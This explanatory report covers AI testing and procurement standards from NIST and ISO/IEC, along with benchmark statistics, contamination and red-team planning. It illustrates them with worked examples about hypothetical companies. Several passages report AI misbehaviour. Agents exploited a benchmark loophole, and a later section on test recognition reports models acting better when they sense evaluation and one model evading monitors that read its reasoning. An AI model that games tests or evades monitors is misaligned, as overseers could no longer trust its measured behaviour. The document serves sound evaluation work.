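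In a pilot with 20 adversarial scenarios, a model running on the buyer's own computers scored 7.13 out of 10 but failed a prompt injection test. A commercial cloud model avoided that weakness in 15 scenarios but failed a mandatory requirement on where it processes Brazilians' data. A strict buyer would have rejected both. The pilot is too small to support many conclusions about the models, and the researchers chose the scoring weights themselves. But it shows how much a buyer has to add to the NIST texts before using them to pass or fail a model.

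### The argument over flexibility

NIST intended the framework for organisations of any size, in any sector and for any use of AI. A mandatory list that suited a company training its own models would overwhelm a firm like B, and one written for B would cover little of what A does. A voluntary text can also include useful ideas that nobody yet knows how to measure. In the profile, NIST describes the science of AI measurement and safety as generally immature.

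The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) relied on this immaturity in its comments on the first draft of AI 800-1, asking NIST to label practices "aspirational" where no technical guidance exists for carrying them out. That seems fair to companies, which could otherwise face criticism for failing to do something nobody can do. But the label could give them an excuse to put off difficult work, unless NIST removed it as methods improved.

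Critics want firmer limits, and the Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) lists risk thresholds first among the five changes the group requested from NIST. The case for thresholds is strongest for mass-casualty weapons, because a company that sets its limit too high endangers people who never chose to use its product. It is weaker for problems such as broken links, which customers can notice and avoid by switching providers.

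There is also little evidence about whether the framework works. In *Effectiveness of the AI RMF* (2023), NIST leaves evaluating the framework's effectiveness to future work, including ways to measure whether AI systems become more trustworthy, and encourages users to evaluate it themselves in the meantime. A company that reports using the framework therefore tells customers something about its methods, but there is no established figure for how much those methods reduce harm.

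Some companies also have less freedom than the word "voluntary" suggests. Dhiman reports that US agencies and procurement processes increasingly treat the framework as an expected baseline. Colorado's original AI law recognised the framework, along with ISO/IEC 42001, as a basis for a legal defence, but the state repealed and replaced that law in 2026. Because the framework lets each company choose what to do, those choices need to be visible when a contract or a court relies on it.

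NIST could answer part of the criticism by asking any company that claims to use the profile to publish which actions it adopted, which it left out and why. Every action would remain voluntary, and NIST would not have to set a common threshold. Company A could still choose its 3% limit, but an insurer could compare that limit with a competitor's before signing a contract.

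## Planning tests and red-team exercises with the ISO/IEC testing standards

Company A's risk scores and release limits depend on test results. A provider can plan the tests with the quality model in ISO/IEC 25059, a structured list of properties that an AI system can have. TS 25058 gives guidance on evaluating those properties, and the ISO/IEC 42119 series covers testing, including red-teaming. These documents help a tester decide what to examine and how to record it, but they set almost no pass marks.

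### From a requirement to a recorded result

Suppose company A promises customers that its chatbot "summarises documents reliably". Nobody can test that sentence as it stands. A turns it into a test in six steps:

1. **Choose a quality characteristic.** "Reliably" could mean that the summaries are right, that they stay right when a document is badly scanned, or that the service is always available. A chooses the first, which ISO/IEC 25059 calls functional correctness.
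2. **Define a measure.** A counts the share of summaries with a serious error, meaning a wrong or missing amount, date, name or obligation.
3. **Set an acceptance criterion.** No more than 3% of summaries may contain a serious error.
4. **Design the cases.** The test team collects 400 documents in the same mix that customers upload. A quarter are contracts.
5. **Run them.** The chatbot summarises each document three times, because its answers vary, which gives 1,200 summaries.
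6. **Record the result.** The team keeps the documents, summaries, marks, date and component versions, and notes any departure from the plan.

Thirty summaries (2.5%) contain a serious error, so the chatbot passes. But 21 of those 30 are summaries of contracts. The serious-error rate is 7% for the 300 contract summaries and 1% for the rest, so a customer who uploads only contracts would not consider the chatbot reliable.

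The fault is in step 3, where A set one limit for all documents. TS 25058 (ISO/IEC, 2024) recommends testing a model on data from known groups to detect bias, and the same idea works for document types. A should leave the pass in the record, hold back the feature for contracts, and set a limit for each document type before the next test.

### The quality model and its evaluation guidance

ISO/IEC 25059 extends ISO/IEC 25010, a quality model for ordinary software that already covers properties such as security and ease of maintenance. It divides quality into product quality, which concerns the system itself, and quality in use, which concerns what happens when people use the system in a particular setting.

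The table lists the properties the standard adds or changes for AI. The meanings paraphrase the draft that ISO/IEC (2022) circulated for a vote, and the measures are examples for a chatbot.

| Property | Meaning | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Functional correctness | Gives correct results with the precision needed | Share of summaries with a serious error |
| Functional adaptability | Learns from data or earlier actions and uses this later | Share of later answers that use a user's correction |
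| Robustness | Keeps up its performance in any circumstances | Fall in correct answers when questions contain spelling mistakes |
| User controllability | Lets a user step in at the right time | Time for an answer to stop after the user presses "stop" |
| Intervenability | Lets an operator step in soon enough to prevent harm | Time staff need to switch off a faulty feature |
| Transparency | Gives people appropriate information about the system | Share of trial users who know what the chatbot is not for |
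| Societal and ethical risk mitigation | Reduces potential risks to society | Difference in error rates between languages |

The entry on correctness matters most for generative AI. ISO/IEC changed its description because AI systems that work with probabilities usually make some errors. One wrong sum in a payroll program is a fault to repair, but a chatbot's provider has to decide how many wrong answers it can accept, and of what kind.

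Higher scores aren't always better, either. The draft warns that adaptability can reinforce a human bias. A chatbot that accepts every correction from its user, even a wrong one, would score perfectly on the measure in the table, so half the test cases should contain false corrections.

A provider can also use the model to find gaps in its requirements. If A's list has ten entries on correctness and none on intervenability, it doesn't cover how fast staff could switch off a faulty feature. The model is less useful for finding specific harms, since it has no separate entries for weapons or self-harm. NIST's twelve risks are a better starting point for those.

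The first edition of ISO/IEC 25059, from June 2023, is still the published one. National members voted on a draft second edition between December 2025 and March 2026, according to the cover reproduced in SIST (2026). arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, a reference page on software quality, includes environmental sustainability among the added properties and lists safety as a separate characteristic. A contract that names a property should therefore cite the edition.

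TS 25058 goes through the quality model's properties one by one. It "does not state exact measurements and thresholds", because these depend on the system. For properties that AI shares with other software, such as availability, it often just refers the reader to ISO/IEC 25023, an older standard on software measures.

The guidance is more detailed on robustness. It recommends testing under normal conditions, during rare or abnormal events and under attack, and finding the system's breaking points. If Company A had tested documents of 50, 100, 200 and 300 pages before raising its upload limit to 300, it would probably have found the length at which the chatbot started to invent passages.

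TS 25058 suggests checking whether control functions work correctly, how long they take, whether they still work during a fault, and how many operations they need. These checks apply easily to a "stop" button.

Some of the advice fits a chatbot poorly. For example, ISO/IEC recommends that business users help choose settings such as the cut-off point a classification system uses to sort items into categories, but a chatbot has no single cut-off. The recommendation is still useful to A, because it has to decide how cautious its filters should be, and engineers shouldn't make that decision alone.

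ISO/IEC is working on a second edition of 25058 that will include quality measures. These measures would help A with step 2, but not with the limit in step 3.

### The ISO/IEC 42119 series

Four parts of the series matter here. Only part 2 is published, so the entries for the others describe what ISO/IEC plans.

| Part and title | What it specifies | What it leaves to the tester |
|---|---|---|
| 2, Overview of testing AI systems | How to apply ISO/IEC's general software testing standards to AI, starting from risks | Which risks matter, how much testing is enough, and the pass mark |
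| 3, Verification and validation analysis of AI systems | Approaches including formal methods, simulation and evaluation | Which approach suits the system |
| 7, Red teaming | How to plan, carry out, document and report a red-team exercise on any AI system | The harms to look for, the team and the time |
| 8, Quality assessment of prompt-based text-to-text systems that utilize generative AI | Concepts, requirements and guidance for assessing systems such as chatbots, and for interpreting the results | Quantities such as the number of prompts |

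Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2025) explains how the ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 series on software testing applies to AI. It relies on requirements in two documents from that series, one on test processes and the other on test documentation. A tester who wants to conform to part 2 therefore needs both of those documents as well, which adds to the cost.

Under part 2, company A would identify a risk, such as outdated medical guidelines in its training data, and then choose the level at which to test for it. It could look for the outdated guidelines in the data, question the model about them, or check whether the finished chatbot repeats them. Part 2 has separate sections on test types for data quality and for AI models. The company also needs to measure coverage, which is how much of the system the tests have reached. An annex gives an example risk assessment.

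ISO/IEC sent the first final draft of part 3 back to the committee in October 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025). Formal methods use mathematics to prove that a system has a property. A provider might use them on a small component, such as the code that controls who can see a conversation, but would struggle to use them on a whole chatbot, because nobody can write "gives a helpful answer" as a formula.

Part 8 is the closest match for company A's chatbot. In its proposal, ISO/IEC describes current assessment methods as fragmented and wants consistent, reproducible ones that make results comparable. The proposal also rules out specific quantities, such as a minimum number of prompts.

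These two aims conflict. One laboratory could test A's chatbot with 50 prompts and another with 5,000, both following part 8, without producing comparable results. ISO/IEC has a reason to leave out the numbers, since a recipe assistant needs less testing than a medical one. But somebody still has to set them, and a customer who wants to compare two chatbots should specify the same prompts, or at least the same number and kind, for both.

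The proposal also limits red-teaming in part 8 to prompt-based safety tests. It leaves out attacks such as corrupting the training data, so a provider that follows part 8 alone would still need security testing. Part 7 is unfinished too, so a provider that claims to have tested "in accordance with ISO/IEC 42119-7" is citing a draft.

### Why generative output is hard to test

A test of ordinary software compares the output with an expected result. A request like "summarise this contract" could have hundreds of good answers, and a tester cannot list them all.

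TS 25058 includes metamorphic testing, which doesn't require such a list. It checks whether a known change to the input has the right effect on the output. Suppose a contract allows 30 days for payment. The tester asks a chatbot for a summary, changes the contract to 60 days and asks again. The second summary should give the new period and otherwise mean the same as the first. This method can miss consistent errors, so a chatbot that leaves the cancellation fee out of both summaries would still pass.

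The guidance therefore lists other methods, including cases that users or customers define, comparison with a similar system, scenarios based on identified risks, and field trials. Field trials matter when real use may differ from the test conditions, as it usually does for a chatbot that people can ask about anything. The proposal for part 8 adds red-teaming. Because the tester can respond to each answer, this method suits output that is hard to predict.

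Answers to the same question also vary, partly because a chatbot usually generates text with some randomness. TS 25058 recommends measuring how unpredictable a system is, and the simplest way is to repeat each test case.

Suppose A asks 200 questions five times each and finds 20 bad answers in 1,000. If four questions fail every time, A has four specific faults to repair. If 20 questions each fail once, the weakness is much more widespread. A single run of the 200 questions would show about four failures either way, so A couldn't tell which problem it had. Engineers can often reduce the variation by changing the chatbot's settings for a test, but they are then testing a version that customers don't use.

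The third difficulty is marking, because two reviewers can disagree about whether a summary is misleading. The result then depends partly on who marked it. TS 25058 suggests a panel of experts when an AI system replaces expert judgement. A provider can make any panel more consistent by writing a marking guide with examples, having two people mark each answer separately, and reporting how often they disagreed.

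Many providers use another model as the grader because it can mark thousands of answers cheaply. They should first compare its marks with those of human graders. Suppose A's grader catches 75% of bad answers but also marks 5% of good answers as bad. If 10% of A's answers are bad, the grader marks 12% as bad, which looks close enough. If A then improves its chatbot until only 1% of answers are bad, the grader marks 5.7% as bad, and most of those answers are fine. The same grader is no longer accurate enough, so A has to check it again as the chatbot improves.

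TS 25058 recommends building the training, validation and testing sets from different data. If a model was trained on much of the web, its training data may include a public test and its answers, so A needs some questions it has written itself and never published.

### A red-team exercise from scope to report

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and the tester sets its target in advance. In a red-team exercise, people or tools search for failures and adapt to what they find. The number of failures they find therefore depends on their skill and how long they search, and doesn't show how often ordinary users will encounter a problem.

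*Red-teaming* can mean more than typing difficult prompts. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces the practice from military war games through cybersecurity and describes it as a critical thinking exercise that goes beyond testing by technical people. A's red team should therefore be free to question the plan for a feature, including whether A should offer it. The paper also warns that red-teaming is only a small part of the tools that AI safety and security need.

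ISO/IEC's scope for part 7 covers identifying risks and objectives, planning and running the exercise, reporting, and where red-teaming belongs in a system's life cycle. Until ISO/IEC publishes the text, a provider has to write its own procedure. Company A's procedure could work as follows.

The scope names the version of the chatbot and the harms to look for. A takes four harms from its risk assessment: dangerous medical advice, encouragement of self-harm, leaks of personal data, and help with weapons. It reserves a fifth of the time for anything else the team thinks of, because the list covers only harms A already knows about.

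The team has eight members: three security testers, a doctor, a social worker, a chemist, and two people who use the chatbot at work. None of them built the chatbot. At least two speak Spanish, because A's earlier tests found more dangerous errors in Spanish. A gets legal advice on material that testers may not lawfully create or keep, and lets any member stop working on disturbing subjects.

Four testers have only the access a customer has. The other four can also read the standing instructions and see which filter blocked a request, which helps them find weaknesses faster. If only the second group finds a problem, outsiders may find it harder to discover, but A shouldn't assume it will stay hidden.

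A rates the severity of findings on the five levels from its risk assessment, which run from inconvenience to many deaths, so that the findings can go straight into that assessment. The levels describe physical harm, so A has to decide where a leak of personal data belongs. It places a leaked home address at level 3, alongside an injury that needs treatment. Any problem at level 3 or above blocks the release.

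The exercise lasts at least ten working days, or 640 hours for the whole team. If the last 80 hours have produced a new problem at level 3 or above, A adds another 80 hours. Without this rule, managers could end the exercise as soon as the findings became inconvenient. A finding at level 5 stops work on that subject at once, and the team leader tells senior management the same day.

Suppose the team finds 23 problems: one at level 4, five at level 3 and seventeen lower. After the engineers make their fixes, testers who didn't work on the fixes retest the six serious problems. They repeat each original request 20 times and try 20 reworded versions. Five problems don't return. The sixth doesn't return with the original wording but does with four of the reworded versions, so the release remains blocked. The testers also ask harmless questions on the same subjects, because a filter can appear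 to solve a problem by refusing everything.

The report gives the scope, versions, team, access and hours, then each finding with its severity and retest result. It also lists what nobody tested. "We found no help with weapons" is weak evidence if the chemist spent three hours on the subject, and much stronger evidence if the chemist spent 80. A keeps the exact steps for the most dangerous findings in a restricted annex, which an assessor can read under supervision.

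### A test plan for company A's chatbot

Company A writes this plan for version 3.3, its next release. All the figures are invented, like those in A's earlier tests.

> The test team tests the complete chatbot, including its filters and standing instructions, in English and Spanish and with the settings users get. It writes new questions and keeps them out of the training data. Two reviewers who did not work on the release grade each answer, and a third settles disagreements. The team records the date, the component versions, every answer and every grade. If anyone changes the model, filters, standing instructions or input limits, the team repeats the tests the change could affect. Nobody changes a criterion after the first run. The head of testing approves the release only if the chatbot passes every test.

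| Property or risk | Measure and cases | Pass criterion | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional correctness | Answers with an unsupported claim, from 1,000 questions about uploaded documents | No more than 2% for each type of document | A's existing objective, now applied to each type |
| Health risk | Dangerous errors in 5,000 answers to health questions, marked by doctors | No more than 8 | A's limit of 10 injuries a year |
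| Robustness | Fall in correct answers when 500 questions contain spelling mistakes | No more than 2 percentage points | The result for version 3.2 |
| Consistency | Questions with contradictory answers, from 200 questions asked five times each | No more than 5% | The test team's judgement |
| User controllability | Time to stop an answer, in 100 attempts | Under 1 second every time | A trial in which users pressed the button again after about a second |
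| Intervenability | Time for staff to switch off a feature, in three drills | Under 15 minutes each time | A's contract with company B |
| Excessive refusal | Refusals of 500 harmless questions about health and chemistry | No more than 3% | The rate at which trial users began to give up |
| Deliberate misuse | Red-team exercise of at least 640 hours | No unresolved problem at level 3 or above | A's release policy for the level; its budget for the hours |

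None of the pass criteria comes from ISO/IEC. The health figure has the clearest derivation. A accepts up to 10 injuries a year and assumes that one dangerous answer in 100 causes an injury, so it can accept 1,000 dangerous answers in 300,000 conversations, or 0.33%. That would be about 17 in a sample of 5,000, but A allows only 8 to leave a margin for chance. If one dangerous answer in 20 causes an injury, the limit of 8 is far too high.

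This test also takes each doctor more than 80 hours, at one minute an answer. A could save most of that time by having only 500 answers marked, but that would be too few to show that the rate is below 0.33%, even with a perfect result.

The robustness criterion only requires that the chatbot not get worse, which is a poor choice if version 3.2 was already bad, so an assessor should ask for the earlier result as well as the new one. The consistency figure is based only on judgement, so A marks it as provisional in the plan and sets a date to review it, after the team has seen which contradictions users complain about.

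If an outside laboratory runs the functional correctness test, its conformity with ISO/IEC 17025 shows that it can measure the error rate properly, but does not show that 2% is the right limit.

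## Running benchmarks and reporting their uncertainty

A benchmark score is an estimate that depends on which questions the tester asked, how many times, with what settings, and how the tester counted the answers. NIST covered these choices in 2026 in AI 800-2, a draft on running benchmarks, and AI 800-3, a report on the statistics.

### NIST's draft on running benchmarks

AI 800-2 covers automated benchmark evaluations, in which software runs a benchmark on a language model or AI agent and scores the answers. NIST released a draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. In early December, NIST's list of AI news showed no final version.

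NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary. The main readers are technical staff at developers, deployers and outside evaluators. The draft has three parts: setting objectives and selecting benchmarks, implementing and running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. In practice these come to six steps. Company B, whose service answers policyholders' questions for insurers, could follow them like this (the figures are invented):

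1. **State the objective.** B wants to know how often its service is wrong about whether a travel policy covers a claim. This step is easy to skip, and NIST has observed that many AI evaluations don't state precisely what they measured.
2. **Choose the benchmark.** A public test of legal reasoning would show something about company A's model, but nothing about B's policy documents. B writes 1,000 difficult questions about exclusions instead.
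3. **Fix the protocol.** Before the first run, B records the versions of the model, instructions and documents, the reasoning effort, the tools, the number of runs and the scoring rule. It decides that a refusal counts as a wrong answer and that a failed connection doesn't.
4. **Run the test.** B tries 20 spare questions first to find faults in its own software, then runs all 1,000 and keeps every answer.
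5. **Analyse the results.** B finds 40 wrong answers, a rate of 4%, and calculates how far chance could have moved that figure.
6. **Report them.** B gives the rate, the margin of error and the protocol, in enough detail for someone else to repeat the test.

Reports often leave out the protocol, and a score can then change without readers knowing why. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, its web page first gave the model a "hallucination rate" of 4.2%, as Fortune (2026) found from archived copies. A few hours later the page gave 2%, and the figure for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had fallen from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of performance. A buyer who compared the early figure for one model with the late figure for the other would have misjudged the difference between them.

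NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't meet every objective, and thinks they may be most useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) asks NIST to address evaluation for certification and to consider readers without technical training who rely on the results. A certification body also has to decide in advance what happens when a score is too close to the limit to tell whether it passes.

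### The margin of error of a failure rate

The standard error measures how much a result would typically vary from one set of questions to another. For a proportion, the formula is:

> standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of wrong answers and n is the number of independent answers. For B's 40 wrong answers in 1,000:

> √(0.04 × 0.96 / 1,000) = 0.0062, or 0.62 percentage points

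A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 1.2 points, on each side of the measured rate. B can report a rate of 4%, with an interval from 2.8% to 5.2%. If B repeated the test many times with new questions of the same kind, about 95% of the intervals it calculated this way would contain the true rate.

The formula doesn't hold if the answers aren't independent. Suppose B wrote only 200 questions and ran each five times. It still has 1,000 answers, 40 of them wrong, but a question answered wrong once is likely to be answered wrong again, so the repeats add less information than new questions would. The correction depends on the number of runs per question, m, and the within-prompt correlation, r. A correlation of 0 means two answers to the same question are no more alike than answers to different questions, and 1 means the answers to any one question are all right or all wrong.

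> corrected standard error = standard error × √(1 + (m − 1) × r)

With five runs and a correlation of 0.5, the multiplier is √3, or about 1.73. The margin grows from 1.2 to 2.1 points, so the interval is 1.9% to 6.1%. The table compares four designs with the same 4% rate and correlation.

| Design | Answers to mark | Margin at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 questions, once each | 1,000 | 1.2 points |
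| 200 questions, once each | 200 | 2.7 points |
| 200 questions, five times each | 1,000 | 2.1 points |
| 200 questions, 100 times each | 20,000 | 1.9 points |

B gains far more from writing 800 new questions than from running the old ones thousands of times. Repeated runs are still useful because they show which questions the model fails every time.

The margin can also decide whether B passes. Suppose an insurer accepts a rate of up to 6% on these difficult questions. If B's measured rate is 4%, the whole interval lies below 6% with 1,000 separate questions, but extends above it with 200 questions run five times. In the second case, B passes if the contract requires only the measured rate to be below 6%, and fails if it requires the whole interval to be. The contract should specify which rule applies, since B has an incentive to prefer the easier one once it has seen the result.

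### What zero failures can show

If a test finds no failures, the standard error formula gives zero, which wrongly implies certainty. The tester can instead calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. So zero failures in 300 trials shows, at 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick approximation of this limit.

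This is a one-sided limit. A two-sided 95% interval would reach about 1.2%, so a report should name the method it used.

A rate just under 1% could still mean nearly 3,000 failures in 300,000 conversations a year. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. Repeats weaken the evidence here too. If the 300 trials are 60 questions run five times each, and each question either always passes or always fails, the tester effectively has only 60 trials and can rule out only rates above about 5%.

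The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. OpenAI similarly notes in the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a technical report on the model, that observing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

### Comparing two versions

Suppose B changes its instructions and the new version gives 30 wrong answers in 1,000 instead of 40. If B used different questions for each version, the difference of 1 percentage point has a margin of error of 1.6 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

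B learns more by giving both versions the same questions and counting the ones whose result changed. If the new version corrected ten answers and spoiled none, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about once in 500 tests. If it corrected 30 and spoiled 20, chance would do so about once in five. Each version's total score is the same in both cases, so B should report the number of answers corrected and spoiled along with the totals.

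### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

NIST published AI 800-3 as a finished report in February 2026. According to NIST's *New Report*, testers often give a single accuracy figure without saying whether it describes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, or generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions.

When B runs its 200 questions five times, the margin for generalized accuracy is 2.1 points, which allows for the chance that B picked unusually easy or hard questions. The margin for accuracy on those 200 questions alone is 0.9 points, because the only source of chance is variation between runs. An insurer deciding whether to buy the service needs the larger margin. NIST found that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so a clear lead on a leaderboard may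 not extend to new questions.

The report demonstrates a method called a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability, and uses both to predict the chance of a correct answer. NIST applied it to 22 language models and three well-known benchmarks. Its estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from simpler methods, usually with narrower margins of error.

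The method also separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A group of models averaged about 83% on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems. One task involved reading simple tables, and the other involved judging whether arguments were logically valid. The models' results on each table question were more consistent than on the logic task, but varied more between questions. An engineer could look for what the failed table questions have in common. For the logic task, asking several times and comparing the answers might help more.

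These gains depend on extra assumptions about the data, though the method offers some ways to check them. A small company like B can instead average the five results for each question, then divide the standard deviation of the 200 averages by √200. This simpler approach will usually give a wider margin than the model-based one, but B doesn't have to estimate a correlation or defend a statistical model to its customers.

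Neither method can correct for an unrepresentative set of questions. B chose difficult questions, so its 4% is a poor estimate of the rate ordinary policyholders will encounter.

### How the measure decides the result

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, show how much a model's score depends on what counts as success. Their benchmark has 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture, in 136 families of four close variants. They ran each prompt six times on 18 models, without tools, and calculated several scores from the same answers. The table gives the scores for three of the models, each at the highest effort level tested.

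| What counts as success | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of 16 answers across a family is right | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| A single answer is right | 97.8% | 95.6% | 91.2% |
| All four answers to one prompt are right | 97.5% | 93.8% | 87.8% |
| All 16 answers across a family are right | 92.4% | 80.5% | 63.0% |

Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind when all 16 answers have to be right. Small error rates add up over 16 answers, but less than they would if the errors were independent. If each of Opus's answers had an independent 91.2% chance of being right, it would get all 16 right only 23% of the time. It gets them all right 63% of the time because its errors cluster on certain prompts. This clustering makes a model more consistent than its average score suggests, and it also widens the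 margin of error.

The choice of measure can change which model ranks higher. GPT-6.1 Sol scores higher than Gemini 4 Carbon on a single try (96.1% to 95.6%) but lower on full consistency (79.1% to 80.5%). Both consistency scores have a margin of error of 6.4 points, so this evidence is not a sound basis for choosing between the two models.

A single-try score suits a user who reads each answer and can spot a mistake. A company that runs 16 simple steps automatically, without anyone checking them, needs the consistency score. The "at least one right" score is useful only if something can pick out the right answer.

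Other scoring decisions have smaller but visible effects. Kelly and colleagues count refusals as failures because the questions are harmless, which lowers Claude Opus 5.5's consistency score from 67.4% to 63.0%. For scores of 100%, they use a Wilson interval, whose width doesn't shrink to zero, and report a range of 97.3% to 100%.

Kelly and colleagues also kept only prompts that at least one model from a test panel had failed, so a buyer can't use the scores to estimate how often a model fails on easy questions in general. The questions are also slightly less easy than the title suggests. People working without tools got 90.8% of the original prompts right, after the researchers had removed those that fewer than three of four people could solve.

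### What a "hallucination rate" counts

The testing firm Artificial Analysis defines "hallucination rate" more narrowly than most readers would expect. On its AA-Omniscience test of factual knowledge, the rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly out of those it doesn't answer correctly. It measures how often the model guesses when it doesn't know. The 59% rate the firm reported for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in November 2026 therefore doesn't mean that 59% of the model's answers were false.

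The next table uses two invented models and 1,000 questions.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 900 | 400 |
| Wrong answers | 50 | 120 |
| Declined to answer | 50 | 480 |
| Hallucination rate (wrong ÷ not correct) | 50% | 20% |
| Wrong answers ÷ all questions | 5% | 12% |
| Wrong answers ÷ answers given | 5.3% | 23% |

Model Y has the lower hallucination rate but gives more than twice as many wrong answers. In Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, LFM3-1.7B, whose name suggests a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, 8%. A model that knows little can still get a low rate by declining to answer most of the questions it doesn't know the answer to.

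The measure still has a good purpose. Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that a test that rewards correct answers without penalising wrong ones gives models and the companies that train them an incentive to attempt every question. The firm's main score for the test therefore subtracts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. It runs from −100 to 100. On a simple count of correct minus wrong answers, X would score 85 and Y would score 28.

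OpenAI's 2% for GPT-6 Astra and the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra are both called "hallucination rates". The models differ, but most of the gap probably comes from the questions and how each company calculates the rate. A contract that limits the "hallucination rate" should define the numerator and denominator.

### Contamination

Contamination means that a model was exposed to the test questions or their answers before the test. Suppose 300 of a public benchmark's 1,000 questions were in a model's training data. The model answers those 300 correctly and fails 40 of the other 700. The reported failure rate is 4%, but the rate on new questions is 5.7%. The margin of error doesn't include this difference, because more questions from the same source would also be contaminated.

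Testers have three main defences:

- **Keep questions private.** Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their prompts and kept 432 back. A private set loses some of its protection when a tester sends it to a provider's servers, so an assessor should get a promise that the provider won't keep or train on it.
- **Use new material.** OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement, reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen older flaws in training, OpenAI also built a version from flaws found in the previous three months.
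- **Let someone else hold the data.** NIST's AI Technology Evaluation tests models on data they haven't seen. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, it will begin with models that process both images and text, so it doesn't yet offer much to a provider of a text chatbot.

An agent can also find answers during a test. SWE-bench, a benchmark of programming tasks, had a loophole that let agents look through a project's version history. In its guidance on cheating in agent evaluations, NIST recommends sharing transcripts, the full records of what an agent did. SWE-bench had published its transcripts, so outsiders could work out how far the loophole had affected the scores. NIST also suggests sharing only a representative part of the transcripts to keep the remaining tasks private. This advice is fairly practical, but it helps only with cheating that leaves a trace.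 It doesn't help when a model memorised an answer in training, because the transcript looks like skilled work.

### Differences in effort and tools

Many models have settings for how much reasoning they do before answering. Kelly and colleagues found that raising Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high effort increased its share of fully consistent families from 63.1% to 80.5%. Nearly all the benefit was outside vision: the score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. More effort isn't always better. Artificial Analysis lists a hallucination rate of 4% for the same model at medium effort, and in October it reported 11% at high effort.

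The harness, the software that gives a model its tasks, tools and memory, can matter even more. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test. Willison notes that it scored 62.7% with the default ARC-AGI harness, at a cost of $26,000. Another harness keeps the model's reasoning from one request to the next and shortens long conversations so that the model can build on earlier work.

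Both results can be fair. The higher one shows what the model can do with good support, which matters for judging whether it could be dangerous. The lower one can be compared with other models' results in the same harness. A customer needs a third figure, for the product as sold, because if B runs A's model at low effort to save money, A's high-effort score is a poor guide to B's service.

NIST's guidance covers this problem better than the other two. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), a guide to running evaluations, refers readers to AI 800-2 for more on agents' reliability, the design of the software around them and the closed environments in which they run. But NIST's guidance is voluntary, so two companies may choose different settings. An assessor who wants comparable scores has to set the same effort, tools, time and spending limit for everyone, or ask for results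 at several settings.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave better during the test. Suppose B searches the model's written reasoning for remarks such as "this looks like a test" and finds them for 200 of the 1,000 questions. Two of those 200 answers are wrong (1%), compared with 38 of the other 800 (4.75%). The overall error rate is still 4%, but 4.75% may be closer to what policyholders will experience. The questions the model recognised may also have been easier, so B should rewrite them to look like real messages and run them again.

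Nolan (2025) had already reported, in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised that it was being tested. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra covers a related behaviour, in which the model reasons about how someone will grade or reward it. The later card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in a November 2026 review, reported more signs that the model knew when OpenAI was evaluating it. In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. That makes B's search less reliable, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

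Models seem to recognise public benchmarks as tests more easily than private ones. Kili Technology, a data company, reports that Meta found its model Muse Spark flagged a likely test in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks and 2.0% from new internal ones. The model may have seen the public tests in training, or the internal ones may look more like ordinary requests. In either case, private questions copied from real use help reduce both contamination and recognition.

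NIST gives the least guidance on this problem, which its announcements of AI 800-2 and AI 800-3 don't mention. No statistical model can recover behaviour that didn't occur during the test. NIST's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes AI tools for finding cheating in transcripts, and testers could use similar tools to look for signs that a model recognised the test. A provider can also compare its test results with a sample of real conversations after release. If the failure rate in those conversations is well above the range given by the test's margin of error, the questions, the settings or the model's behaviour must have differed between the test and real use.

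### The zero drafts and other unfinished work

NIST is also piloting "zero drafts" on two topics. These are early proposals for standards that it plans to hand to standards organisations for formal development. In July 2026 it released a draft on public documentation of AI models and datasets, and it accepted comments until 16 September. The draft lists the fields that such a document should or could contain, which might make providers' documents easier to compare.

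The other zero draft, on testing, evaluation, verification and validation, was still an outline at the end of July. NIST plans a general framework of concepts and objectives that leaves out specific test methods, so it probably won't specify how many questions to ask or which margin to report. NIST's *Outline* asks reviewers how the approach would fit with existing ISO/IEC guidance on testing. Both texts could change again once a standards organisation takes them up.

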